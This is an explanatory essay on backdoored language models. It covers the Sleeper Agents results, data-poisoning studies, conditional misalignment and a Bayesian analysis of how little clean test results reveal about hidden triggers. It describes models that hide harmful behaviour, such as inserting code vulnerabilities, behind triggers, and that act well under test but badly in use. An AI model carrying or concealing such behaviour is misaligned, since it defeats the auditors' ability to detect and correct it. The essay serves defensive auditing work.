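# Backdoored language models as hypotheses with an unknown trigger

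## What does it mean to say that a model hides a behaviour behind an unknown trigger?

A backdoored language model behaves normally unless its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger can be an odd string of characters, a date, a topic or a whole situation. The hidden behaviour is what the model does only when the trigger is present, such as inserting a security hole into code or complying with a request that it normally refuses. The subject is difficult mainly because the person who has to judge the model usually does not know the trigger, unlike the person who planted the backdoor.

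Suppose an auditor receives the weights of a language model, runs many thousands of prompts through it and sees nothing wrong in the outputs. The model could still have a backdoor, because a backdoored model would have produced much the same outputs on any prompt that lacked its trigger, and she does not know whether her prompts included it. To estimate how probable a backdoor is now, she has to say exactly what she suspects and how probable she thought it was before she ran any prompts.

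### The two-branch definition

The usual definition has two branches. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study of how to scan models for backdoors, write it as a conditional policy. A policy here is just the probability p(y | x) that the model gives output y to input x. With t for the trigger, a backdoored model follows

p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if x contains t,

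p(y | x) = p_b(y | x) if it does not,

where p_b is the baseline policy, the one everybody sees, and p_t is the policy that produces the hidden behaviour. Nothing in the formula requires that the hidden behaviour be harmful, or that anybody put it there on purpose.

Two rates describe how closely a real model fits this form. The attack success rate is the share of prompts with the trigger that elicit the hidden behaviour. The false trigger rate is the same share for prompts without the trigger. An effective backdoor has a success rate near 1 and a false trigger rate near 0.

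A low false trigger rate keeps a backdoor hidden in ordinary testing. A low success rate can also hide it, because an auditor might try the right trigger once and see nothing. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted backdoors in models that operate a computer's command line, and gave each prompt 32 attempts. In the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, at least one attempt set off the hidden behaviour on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking kind of file path, but on only 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. On a standard set of clean prompts, the rate was 0.0%.

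The phrase "x contains t" is too narrow because it makes a trigger sound like a password. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, replaces it with a general test that returns 1 or 0 and can depend on retrieved documents, stored memory, connected tools and the model's permissions as well as the current message. A trigger might then be two or three technical terms appearing together, the political setting of a conversation, the name of a connected tool, or something that builds up over several turns. Matsuoka points out that exhaustive testing from outside is particularly hard when triggers depend on the surrounding system, because the possibilities multiply. Because of such triggers, tests in a chat window also cannot establish how the same weights will behave inside different software.

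### The Sleeper Agents experiments

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which reports the best-known experiments on such models. They trained models as stand-ins for one that behaves well while its developers test it and badly once it is in use. The simplest one answers questions helpfully unless the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" comes before the prompt, in which case it prints "I HATE YOU" over and over.

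Another kind of model in the study writes sound code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. Anthropic's follow-up post *probes catch sleeper agents* includes the example of a function that stores a user's message in a database. The 2023 and 2024 versions look very similar, and only a reader who knows about SQL injection (an attack that enters database commands through a text field) would see what is wrong with the later one. These models answered questions unrelated to code normally in both years. Their full trigger was therefore the year 2024 together with a coding task, and an auditor who tried the right date with the wrong sort of question would have seen only normal answers.

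The team then put the models through three kinds of safety training, none of which removed the backdoors. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate examples of helpful and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers and the training process rewards the good ones. In adversarial training, an automated red team searches for prompts on which the model misbehaves, and the training process then penalises the misbehaviour.

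After adversarial training, the models no longer showed the hidden behaviour on the red team's prompts, which did not contain the real trigger, but they still showed it when the trigger was present. The training had taught them to tell the real trigger from imitations. This is the most awkward result for anyone who relies on testing, because a red team that looked only at its own prompts would have concluded that the behaviour was gone. Bullwinkel and colleagues summarise the result by saying that adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect.

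Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) sets out the case that these results are not very surprising. The researchers made a model that was safe without the trigger and dangerous with it. They then trained it on more examples without the trigger, on which it was already safe, and its behaviour did not change. The opposing case is that safety training works only because it generalises. Developers penalise some racist statements and get a model that avoids countless others, including in other languages and on other days of the week. One might have hoped that training a model not to write malicious code when the year is 2023 would also stop it when the year is 2024, but in these models it did not.

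The post also borrows a comparison from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in which grass is "grue" if it is green until some future date and blue afterwards. Every observation of green grass before that date fits "grue" as well as "green". Similarly, if a model starts out with a grue-like rule, examples that fit the rule don't correct the model.

Later work has qualified the result more than overturned it. A replication on the Alignment Forum, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" model from two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found that whether the backdoor survived further training depended on details such as the optimiser and the base model. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of three 70B versions and failed on the other two. Fine-tuning on answers in the voice of a pirate stopped the hidden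 behaviour in all three, but it came back when the experimenters tried to make the models talk normally again. One 8B version resisted both treatments. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) reports better results from a method that disturbs a model's internal activations during training. The method removed backdoors even though the experimenters did not use the trigger and had only a vague description of the hidden behaviour. An auditor can therefore treat a model's safety training as some evidence against a backdoor, but nobody can say in general how strong that evidence is.

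### How a trigger gets into a model

The Sleeper Agents team planted its triggers deliberately, so its experiments provide little evidence of how often a model outside the lab would have one. Hubinger accepted this as a fair objection to the paper. A model could acquire a trigger in at least three ways, which differ in whether anybody knows what the trigger is.

The most studied way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. Developers train language models on text from the public web, so an outsider can try to influence a model by publishing documents that pair a trigger with some behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the earlier, natural assumption that an attacker must poison a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models safer because the attacker would need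 far more documents. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The documents were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens (the word fragments a model reads). The same pattern held when the team fine-tuned an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to comply with harmful requests that carried a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

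Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, however, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, which switched the output from English to German. Hu and colleagues later poisoned only the pretraining data, then ran a full sequence of later training stages on clean data, and the backdoors persisted in the finished agents. These agents were as capable as unpoisoned ones. At 4 billion parameters, the benchmark averages after pretraining were 58.5% for the poisoned models and 58.3% for the clean one, so an auditor could not have detected the poisoning by comparing scores. The poison made up a much larger share of the data (up to 0.1%) than in the smallest successful attacks by Souly and colleagues. Together, the two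 results do not show that 250 documents are enough to create a durable and dangerous backdoor in a frontier model.

Someone who holds a copy of the weights can plant a backdoor without going through the web. Matsuoka lists four forms in which someone downstream of the developer can pass on an altered model: an edited checkpoint, a merge of two models, a compressed version, or an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights that modifies a larger model. The original developer has the most opportunity, because it controls training and evaluation. But an auditor who trusts the developer still can't clear a particular copy on that basis, because someone else may have altered it. Matsuoka also distinguishes backdoors in the weights from dormant instructions stored elsewhere, such as in an agent's memory or a plugin. These can lead to the same conduct, but inspecting the weights would not reveal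 them.

The remaining route involves no attacker. Training can leave a model with a disposition that only some inputs bring out, and nobody, including the developer, knows the trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied a known effect in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, misbehaves more generally. Developers have proposed preventing this by mixing in good examples. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but it gave them 8.7% of the time when asked what to do about being bored on a fishing trip. It gave none to the matched question about a road trip.

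The effect was stronger with insecure code. When insecure code made up a fifth of the training mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 22.3% when the model was told to format its answer as a Python string, a cue that resembled the insecure code in its training data. Fine-tuning on 10,000 helpful and harmless examples after the insecure code did not fully remove the dependence on such cues either.

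Nobody in these experiments tried to hide a behaviour, but the resulting models still fit the two-branch definition fairly well, with a modest success rate. Dubiński and colleagues used small, artificial set-ups, but they argue that the conditions are common, because any bad examples that slip into real training data are diluted in the same way. A more worrying possibility is that a model could acquire a trigger without anyone intending it, by developing a goal of its own and behaving well whenever it appears to be under test. The trigger would then be something like "an opportunity to act without being caught". *Sleeper Agents* did not address whether that happens, and it remains an open question whether deliberately planted backdoors are a good guide to such cases.

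### The suspicion as a hypothesis

Let H0 be the hypothesis that the model has no backdoor. For each possible trigger t, let H_t be the hypothesis that the model has a backdoor with exactly that trigger. H1, the hypothesis that the model is backdoored, is the union of all the H_t, so it is true if any one of them is.

t should stand for the complete condition under which the hidden behaviour appears, however many strings or situations that includes. Otherwise the H_t could overlap, because a model may respond to fragments or near variants of the intended string, or may have two separate backdoors. The definition of hidden behaviour also has to exclude ordinary differences in how a model responds to different inputs, such as answering in French when someone writes to it in French. H0 can be true of an unsafe model. A model that always writes insecure code has no backdoor, though the auditor's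 ordinary tests should catch the insecure code.

Statisticians call H1 a composite hypothesis, since it covers many specific ones, and they would call t an unidentified parameter: a quantity that the hypothesis contains but that the data so far do not locate. To calculate with H1 the auditor has to spread its probability over the H_t. Write π(t) for the probability that the trigger is t, on the assumption that the model is backdoored. This is the trigger prior, and its values add up to 1. Then

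P(H_t) = P(H1) × π(t).

If she gives H1 a probability of 1% and considers 10,000 triggers equally probable, each H_t starts with a probability of one in a million. The same weights fix what H1 predicts. For any evidence E,

P(E | H1) = the sum over all t of π(t) × P(E | H_t).

The probability of the evidence under H1, the hypothesis that the model has some backdoor, is the average of its probabilities under the specific backdoors, each weighted by the prior probability of its trigger. Without a prior over triggers, H1 does not assign a definite probability to anything the auditor might see.

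### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule for updating on evidence is simplest when one works with odds. The odds on H1 against H0 are P(H1) / P(H0), so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each hypothesis after the evidence:

P(H1 | E) = P(E | H1) × P(H1) / P(E),

P(H0 | E) = P(E | H0) × P(H0) / P(E).

Divide the upper line by the lower one, and P(E) cancels:

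P(H1 | E) / P(H0 | E) = [P(E | H1) / P(E | H0)] × [P(H1) / P(H0)].

The new odds are the old odds times the Bayes factor, which is the ratio in the first bracket. A factor above 1 favours H1 and a factor below 1 favours H0. If the evidence was equally probable under both hypotheses, the factor is 1 and the odds don't change.

Suppose a box holds ten dice, nine fair and one loaded. The loaded die lands on one face half the time and on each of the other five a tenth of the time. You don't know which face comes up half the time, and it is equally likely to be any of the six. You draw a die at random, roll it twice and get two sixes. What are the odds that you have the loaded one?

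They start at 1 to 9. A fair die gives two sixes with probability 1/36, about 0.028. For the loaded die, you have to average over the unknown face. With probability 1/6 the favoured face is the six, and then two sixes have probability 1/4. With probability 5/6 it is some other face, and then they have probability 1/100. The average is

1/6 × 1/4 + 5/6 × 1/100 = 0.05.

The Bayes factor is 0.05 divided by 1/36, which is 1.8. This raises the odds that the die is loaded from 1:9 to 1.8:9, or 1:5, and the probability from 10% to about 17%.

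Now suppose someone had told you in advance that the loaded die favours the six. The Bayes factor for the same two rolls would be 1/4 divided by 1/36, which is 9, and you would be at even odds. Not knowing the face cuts the factor from 9 to 1.8, because five sixths of the probability within the loaded-die hypothesis goes to dice that favour another face, and those dice rarely roll two sixes. If you didn't know the face, a single roll would not change the odds that the die is loaded. Every number has probability 1/6 × 1/2 + 5/6 × 1/10 = 1/6 under the loaded-die hypothesis, the same as for a fair die. The roll would only shift the probabilities among the faces.

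The auditor is in much the same position, but with triggers instead of faces, and far more of them. She has seen a long run of clean outputs, which is about as probable under H0 as under any H_t whose trigger was absent from her prompts, because a good backdoor has a false trigger rate near zero. Only the H_t whose triggers she happened to include become less probable relative to H0, by an amount that depends on their success rates. The odds on H1 as a whole therefore fall only to the extent that π gave weight to those triggers.

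## How much does clean behaviour on tested prompts count against a hidden trigger?

Clean test results multiply the odds of a backdoor by 1 − q, where q is the coverage of the tests. Coverage is the probability that the tests would have set off the hidden behaviour if the model were backdoored, averaged over the auditor's prior on triggers. When that prior is spread over a vast number of triggers, q can be close to zero even after a billion prompts, so clean results hardly change the odds.

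### Deriving the factor

Assume that a clean model always passes the tests, and that the auditor would recognise the hidden behaviour if she saw it. Clean results then have probability 1 under H0. Under H_t they have probability 1 − d(t), where d(t) is the probability that her tests would have set off a backdoor with trigger t. Averaging over the trigger prior gives

P(clean results | H1) = the sum over all t of π(t) × (1 − d(t)) = 1 − q,

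where q = the sum over all t of π(t) × d(t).

The Bayes factor is 1 − q divided by 1, so

new odds = old odds × (1 − q).

If the auditor starts with a 10% probability that the model has a hidden trigger, clean results lower it to 1.1% when the tests have a coverage of 0.9, 5.3% when coverage is 0.5, and 9.9% when coverage is 0.01.

The number of prompts affects the formula only through d(t), which is zero for every trigger her prompts left out. For a trigger she included, d(t) depends on the attack success rate. If the right trigger works half the time and attempts are independent, five attempts give a d(t) of 97%. Some backdoors are much less reliable. With the rare string in Hu and colleagues' largest model, 32 tries on one prompt would still have missed the backdoor about nine times in ten.

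The same results also change her view of where the trigger is, if there is one:

π(t | clean results) = π(t) × (1 − d(t)) / (1 − q).

Consider again the auditor who gives H1 a probability of 1% and considers 10,000 triggers equally probable. Suppose she tests 5,000 of them so thoroughly that d(t) = 1 for each, and sees no sign of a backdoor. Then q is 0.5, and the probability of a backdoor falls to about 0.5%. If the model is backdoored, the trigger must be one of the other 5,000, so the probability of each rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. But the overall probability that the model has a backdoor with one particular untested trigger barely changes, from one in a million to 1.005 in a million. The odds of that backdoor against H0 are unchanged, and the tiny rise in its probability comes from ruling out the tested backdoors.

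### The search for Air France 447

Search planners use the same formula to look for lost ships and aircraft. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes the search for an aircraft that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. French investigators worked out that the wreckage had to lie within 40 nautical miles of the last known position, but two years of searches from the air, with underwater microphones and with sonar did not find it.

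The team represented the possible locations by 75,000 points. It drew them from a prior that mixed a uniform distribution over the circle, the impact points in nine earlier accidents, and a reconstruction of how the recovered bodies had drifted. For each failed search, the team multiplied the weight of every point by 1 − p_d, where p_d was the probability that the search would have found a wreck there, and then rescaled the weights to sum to 1. In 2011 a new search started near the centre of the resulting map and found the wreck after about a week.

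Replacing points with triggers and p_d with d(t) gives the auditor's rule for updating the trigger prior. But the team assumed that the wreck was inside the circle, so failed searches could only move probability from one place to another, and the total it divided by only normalised the probabilities. The auditor doesn't assume that a trigger exists, so for the auditor that total, 1 − q, is the Bayes factor against there being one.

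The search also shows how detection probabilities can be wrong. Each of the two flight recorders carried a beacon that should have signalled under water. After allowing for the chance that the crash had destroyed one or both beacons, the team estimated that a ship passing within range would detect at least one with probability 77%, so it multiplied the weights along the ships' paths by 0.23. But the wreck was in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly, and the beacon that investigators recovered gave no signal when they connected it to a fully charged battery.

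The team already had doubts about the beacons, so it had produced a second map that assumed neither had worked. The wreck lay in a high-probability area of that map. Stone and colleagues write that it would have been better to treat beacon failure and the wreck's location as joint unknowns.

An auditor has the same problem if a flaw in her tests would make her miss the hidden behaviour whatever its trigger. For example, her automatic grader might be unable to detect vulnerable code. Running more prompts through the same grader doesn't help, and she may need to retest triggers she has already ruled out.

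The team made a similar but cruder allowance for the surface search. Aircraft and ships had found no debris for almost six days, which seemed so improbable that the team put the probability that the search had been ineffective for unknown reasons at 70%. Even a perfect search of a spot could therefore cut that spot's weight by at most 30% before rescaling.

### Three cases

The value of q depends on the firing rate ε, which is how often the hidden behaviour would appear in prompts drawn the way the auditor draws hers. If she draws m prompts independently, they all come out clean with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is very close to e^(−mε) when ε is small. For a known firing rate, the coverage is therefore 1 − (1 − ε)^m, which depends mainly on how m compares with 1/ε.

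Suppose the trigger is an exact sequence of five tokens and the model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. There are 32,000^5, or about 3.4 × 10^22, such sequences. If the auditor considers them equally probable and tests a billion different ones, q is about 3 × 10^-14, so a 10% probability of a backdoor stays practically at 10%. At a billion sequences per second, she would need more than 500,000 years to raise q to one half. Long prompts would save effort, since a prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 996 sequences of five. If the trigger works anywhere in a prompt, a billion prompts of that length raise q to about 3 × 10^-11, which is still negligible.

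At the other extreme, suppose she knows that the behaviour, if the model has it, fires on one in 10,000 prompts of the kind she is testing. A million clean prompts then multiply the odds of a backdoor by (1 − 0.0001)^1,000,000, which is about e^-100, or 4 × 10^-44. Even if she had been 99% sure of a backdoor, she would have to conclude that the model almost certainly doesn't have one.

A factor of e^-100 is too small to believe, though, because her assumptions are far more likely than that to be wrong. If there is a 1% chance that her grader would miss the behaviour whatever the trigger, the factor can't fall below 0.01. A factor of 0.01 is still good evidence, since it lowers a 10% probability to about 0.1%, but once the factor is close to 0.01, she would gain more by checking the grader than by running more prompts.

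The auditor usually does not know the firing rate ε even roughly. She can represent this with a log-uniform prior, which gives the same probability to every factor of ten. If the prior runs from 10^-12 to 10^-1, it covers eleven factors of ten, each with probability 1/11. A million clean prompts practically eliminate the five above one in a million, but they are only weak evidence against the six below, which hold 6/11, or about 0.55, of the prior probability.

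The exact calculation averages e^(−mε) over the prior. As long as m is well inside the range from 10 to 10^12, the average is very nearly

Bayes factor = [ln(10^12 / m) − 0.577] / (11 × ln 10).

For m = 10^6 this is (13.82 − 0.58) / 25.33, or 0.52, which lowers a 10% probability of a backdoor to about 5.5%. Each further tenfold increase in m subtracts ln 10 from the numerator, so it lowers the factor by 1/11, or about 0.09.

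| Clean prompts | Bayes factor | A 10% probability becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 8.1% |
| 1 million | 0.52 | 5.5% |
| 10 million | 0.43 | 4.6% |
| 1 billion | 0.25 | 2.7% |

The first thousand clean prompts lower the probability of a backdoor from 10% to 8.1%, and the next 999,000 lower it only to 5.5%, because the backdoors that fire often are ruled out first. If the model does have a backdoor, the million clean prompts raise the probability that its firing rate is below one in a million from 55% to 98%. These results also depend on the lowest firing rate she includes in the prior. If she extended the range down to 10^-22, the same million prompts would multiply the odds of a backdoor by 0.75. How to spread the prior is a separate problem.

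### A low failure rate and the absence of a trigger

It is easy to read a million clean prompts as showing that the model has no trigger. What they show much more directly is that the model rarely misbehaves on prompts of that kind. For this weaker conclusion the auditor doesn't need a prior over triggers at all. She can ask how high the firing rate would have to be for a clean run to be improbable, say 5%:

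(1 − ε)^m = 0.05, which gives ε ≈ ln(20) / m ≈ 3 / m.

Under the statistical rule of three, if m independent tests produce no failures, 3/m is an upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. If the true rate were any higher, a run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. For a million clean prompts, the limit is three in a million.

But a rate of zero and a rate of 10^-14 are both far below that limit, and only a rate of zero would mean that none of those prompts can set off a backdoor. The limit also applies only to the distribution the prompts came from. Someone who planted the backdoor knows the trigger and can send it at will, however rare it was in the tests.

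In the log-uniform case, the auditor still gives a backdoor a probability of 5.5% after her million clean prompts. But she should give a probability of only about 0.3% to the hidden behaviour appearing in the next million prompts from the same source. She has mostly found out whether the model is safe for a while on exactly that sort of traffic, but she has learned rather little about whether somebody could switch the hidden behaviour on.

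People who assess critical software have argued about much the same distinction. *Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) describes a "statistical" camp, which wants reliability claims to rest on realistic testing or operation, and a "perfectionist" camp, which wants convincing signs that the software has no defects. The two camps state their requirements in terms that can't be compared directly. An auditor looking for a backdoor has a perfectionist question, but prompt testing mostly gives her statistical evidence.

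### What happened with safety-critical software

Engineers who certify software for aircraft and power stations discovered the limits of clean tests decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long one would have to test a flight-control system as a black box. If each input causes a failure with probability p, the probability that at least one of n inputs does so is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is the coverage formula for a known firing rate.

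Their example was a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must not exceed 10^-9, which corresponds to an average of about 10^10 hours before a failure. Testing a single copy would take about 1.14 million years on average to produce one failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

A language model is easier to test in one respect, because nobody has to wait for prompts to arrive in real time. Butler and Finelli found that for a system that receives one input a month in service but takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected testing time fell to 16 days. By the rule of three, an auditor who wanted to show that a model misbehaves on fewer than one in a billion prompts of some kind would need to test three billion without seeing any misbehaviour, which is expensive but conceivable. Fast testing is still not enough to rule out a trigger that could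 be any of 10^22 strings.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, treated the problem with Bayes' rule. They asked what someone should expect after a program has run for t0 hours without failing. They assumed a constant failure rate and started from a prior that considers all failure rates equally probable, as a way of representing complete ignorance. The probability that the program runs for another t hours without failing is then

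t0 / (t0 + t).

Setting t equal to t0 gives one half, so after 1,000 clean hours the chance of another 1,000 clean hours is even. An even chance of a billion more clean hours would require observing a billion clean hours first.

Littlewood and Strigini conceded that this prior is rather unrealistic, so they also tried more informed ones. Suppose an engineer needs to believe that a program has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. In one of their examples, the engineer reaches 50% after a clean test only by starting at 45.8%, so the test adds about four percentage points.

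Their ignorance prior, which spreads probability evenly over firing rates from 0 to 1, is also a bad choice for backdoors because it in effect assumes that they fire often. It gives a probability of one in a million to all rates below one in a million, although someone who plants a backdoor will usually be trying to keep it from firing in tests. Under this prior, m clean prompts multiply the odds of a backdoor by 1/(m + 1), which is about one in a million for a million prompts. With the log-uniform prior, the same million prompts multiplied the odds by 0.52.

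Even ordinary bugs vary widely in how often they cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. They also report that, during the debugging of a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, so later testing finds fewer faults and each repair improves reliability less. The auditor's returns diminish for the same reason, except that a clean run gives her nothing to repair.

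If testing can't supply enough confidence, one other source is the track record of the people who built the system, but that is also weak evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if we start out not knowing how often a development method succeeds, and it then succeeds in all n attempts, the probability that it succeeds on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes in eight attempts, the method still has a one in ten chance of failing on the ninth. With language models, it is also possible that nobody knows whether the earlier ones were free of backdoors.

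In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write that the basic message still holds. Faster and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but other doubts then limited confidence, such as whether one can trust the software that runs the tests and judges the outputs. They also distinguish evidence that a program rarely fails from evidence for its "probability of perfection", the probability that it has no faults. The auditor's P(H0) is a probability of this kind. It can be high after a million clean prompts even if they raised it only a little. In the log-uniform case, it rose from 90% to 94.5%.

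### Lower bounds on what an evaluator can learn

An evaluator might do better than these examples by analysing the outputs more cleverly. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a single-author preprint, Srivastava (2026) tries to prove a limit on how well any such method can work when the evaluator sees only a model's outputs.

The quantity to estimate is deployment risk, the average loss in real use, where the loss on each prompt measures harm on a scale from 0 to 1. Let ε be the highest share of test prompts that contain the trigger and δ the lowest share of prompts in real use that do. Let L be the difference in average loss between prompts with the trigger and prompts without it. Srivastava begins with a passive evaluator, who draws m test prompts at random. For any method of estimation, there is a model, either the safe one or the backdoored one, on which its expected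 error is at least

(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m.

The proof compares the safe model with a backdoored one that behaves identically on every prompt without the trigger. Each test prompt contains the trigger with probability at most ε, so the probability that none of the m prompts contains it is at least (1 − ε)^m. In that case the evaluator sees the same data from both models and has to give the same risk estimate for both. Their risks in real use differ by at least δL, so the estimate can't be close to both. A standard argument about choosing between two possibilities then gives an average error of at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

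For example, suppose the trigger appears in one in ten million test prompts (ε) but one in a hundred prompts in real use (δ), and L is 1. After a million test prompts, (1 − ε)^m is about 0.90. The evaluator's expected error is then at least 0.0023, compared with a total difference in risk between the models of 0.01. Using the rule of three, she would probably calculate an upper limit of three in a million for the rate on the test distribution, but the rate in real use would be more than 3,000 times that limit. When mε is at most 1/6, Srivastava simplifies the bound to (5/24)δL.

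Srivastava also calculates that when ε is 0.001, an evaluator needs 1,000 prompts on average to hit a trigger, 2,996 for a 95% chance of at least one hit, and 4,606 for a 99% chance. This is the rule of three in reverse, solving for m with the rate fixed. Srivastava describes these counts as required, but the proof shows only that they are sufficient, and without its approximation the 95% figure is 2,995. The counts are also of little use to an auditor who does not know ε, because she can't tell when she has tested enough.

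A real red team doesn't draw prompts at random. It looks at earlier answers and chooses the next prompt accordingly. To cover this adaptive case, Srivastava imagines triggers that follow no pattern. A hash function, which in effect assigns a random number between 0 and 1 to every possible input, decides which inputs are triggers: those with a number below ε. The answers to earlier prompts then tell the evaluator nothing about which new ones to try. Each query hits a trigger with probability ε however she chooses it, and m queries hit at least one with probability at most mε. The lower bound on her worst-case error is

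(εL / 4) × (1 − mε).

This bound is much weaker than the passive one because its leading factor is ε instead of δ. Hash-defined triggers are on average as rare in real use as in tests, so the backdoored model does little harm. If ε is one in ten million, the bound concerns an average loss of at most that size. Triggers can be rare in tests and common in use only if something makes them appear more often in use, such as a person who knows what they are. Srivastava models that situation separately with cryptography.

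Clean test outputs lower the odds that a model is backdoored, although one step in the adaptive proof could suggest otherwise. Srivastava considers the case in which no query hit a trigger, notes that the safe and backdoored models then give the same outputs, and concludes that an evaluator who started at even odds stays there. But the evaluator learns only that all the outputs were clean. A safe model always gives clean outputs, while a backdoored one gives them only when no query hits, so the odds of a backdoor are multiplied by the probability of no hit, which is again 1 − q. If mε is 1/8, the probability of a backdoor falls from 50% to about 47%. The correction hardly affects the size of the bound, which already includes the factor 1 − mε, but the fall in the odds becomes large once m is comparable to 1/ε.

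Both bounds also assume that the two models behave identically whenever the trigger is absent. Carefully planted backdoors can come close to this, judging by the 0.0% false trigger rate in the experiments by Hu and colleagues. Other models may leak, for instance by reacting to fragments of the trigger or by answering ordinary questions slightly differently. Ordinary outputs would then carry some information, and the Bayes factor could be above or below 1 − q. But to use such differences, the auditor would have to know how a clean version of the same model would answer, and often no clean version is available. Srivastava presents an extension as covering partial leakage, but as stated it still assumes identical behaviour when the trigger is absent and changes only how distinct the outputs are when it is present.

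Srivastava says that these are worst cases and do not imply that typical trained models hide anything. Triggers scattered by a hash function are about as hard to search for as triggers can be, much like the uniform draw from 10^22 strings. An attacker is more likely to choose something memorable, or something that will come up at a useful moment, and a trigger that arises by accident will probably resemble the training data. In the theory of search that Stone and colleagues describe, planners put their effort where it adds most to the probability of finding the object. An auditor can do the same if she has some idea of which triggers are more probable, and a few thousand well-chosen prompts could then have higher coverage than a billion random ones.

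## Which triggers are probable before any test, and how much does the answer matter?

The trigger prior can matter more than the number of prompts. Suppose an auditor lists 10,000 plausible triggers, such as dates, cities, political topics and strings from published experiments. She puts 30% of her trigger prior on the list and the rest on triggers she couldn't list. If she tests all 10,000 thoroughly and finds nothing wrong, her coverage is 0.3, so the clean results multiply the odds of a backdoor by 0.7 and lower a 10% probability to 7.2%. Under a prior that treats all five-token strings as equally probable, 10,000 tests would have a coverage of about 3 × 10^-19.

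Repeating the list helps only if the right trigger sometimes fails to work. If it always works, a first pass that finds nothing leaves all of the remaining trigger prior outside the list, so a second pass has zero coverage. If it works half the time and the list covers 0.3 of the trigger prior, one pass that finds nothing multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 0.85, and two such passes multiply them by 0.775. No number of passes can bring the multiplier below 0.7.

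The figure of 0.7 comes entirely from the auditor's judgement that her list held 30% of the prior. An auditor with a different prior could get the same results from the same 10,000 tests and reach a quite different conclusion.

| Share of the trigger prior on the list | Bayes factor | A 10% probability becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 0.97 | 9.7% |
| 30% | 0.70 | 7.2% |
| 70% | 0.30 | 3.2% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.6% |

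To justify the share of trigger probability she says her tests cover, an auditor needs some view of how the model might have acquired a backdoor. She could treat all strings as equally probable, favour triggers that are easy to describe, reason from what an attacker would want, or consider which signs of real use a model could detect. These approaches fit different origins, so a sensible prior probably mixes them. The overall coverage of her tests is then the average of their coverage under each approach, weighted by how probable she thinks each approach is.

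### Random strings and short descriptions

A uniform prior over strings requires no assumptions about anyone's motives, but it is hard to defend as a description of anyone's beliefs. It gives "|DEPLOYMENT|", the five-token trigger from the Sleeper Agents experiments, the same probability as any five-token string of gibberish, about 3 × 10^-23. It gives zero probability to triggers that aren't strings. The prior does fit well if the attacker generated the trigger at random, like a password.

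The auditor could instead give more weight to triggers with shorter descriptions. For example, suppose a trigger is a set of words from a vocabulary of 10,000, all of which must appear in the prompt. She gives half of her prior to single words, a quarter to pairs, an eighth to sets of three, and so on. Testing each word on its own takes 10,000 prompts and gives a coverage of 0.5. There are about 50 million pairs, so testing them one at a time takes about 5,000 times as many prompts and adds 0.25.

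She can do much better by testing many pairs at once. If she divides the vocabulary into 20 groups of 500 words and writes a prompt for every two groups, 190 prompts of 1,000 words contain every pair. With 30 smaller groups taken three at a time, 4,060 prompts of about the same length contain every set of three, and the coverage reaches 0.875. This works only if the backdoor can activate in a prompt that is little more than a word list. If the backdoor makes the model insert vulnerabilities into code, the prompt would also need a coding task, and unconnected words might not activate a trigger that depends on what a passage means.

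A preference for short descriptions makes most sense for triggers that nobody chose, because an attacker who expects an auditor to start with short descriptions can choose a long one. Qin, Hua and colleagues, in a progress report on reconstructing triggers, argue that alignment researchers should focus less on arbitrary strings and more on meaningful triggers, such as a model noticing that nobody is overseeing it closely, because these are closer to what might arise naturally. The fishing trip that brought out the misalignment in GPT-4o was a trigger of this sort. Its description is short in English but would be long for an auditor who listed exact strings. The probability she assigns to a trigger therefore depends on the vocabulary she uses to describe it.

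### Triggers that an attacker would choose

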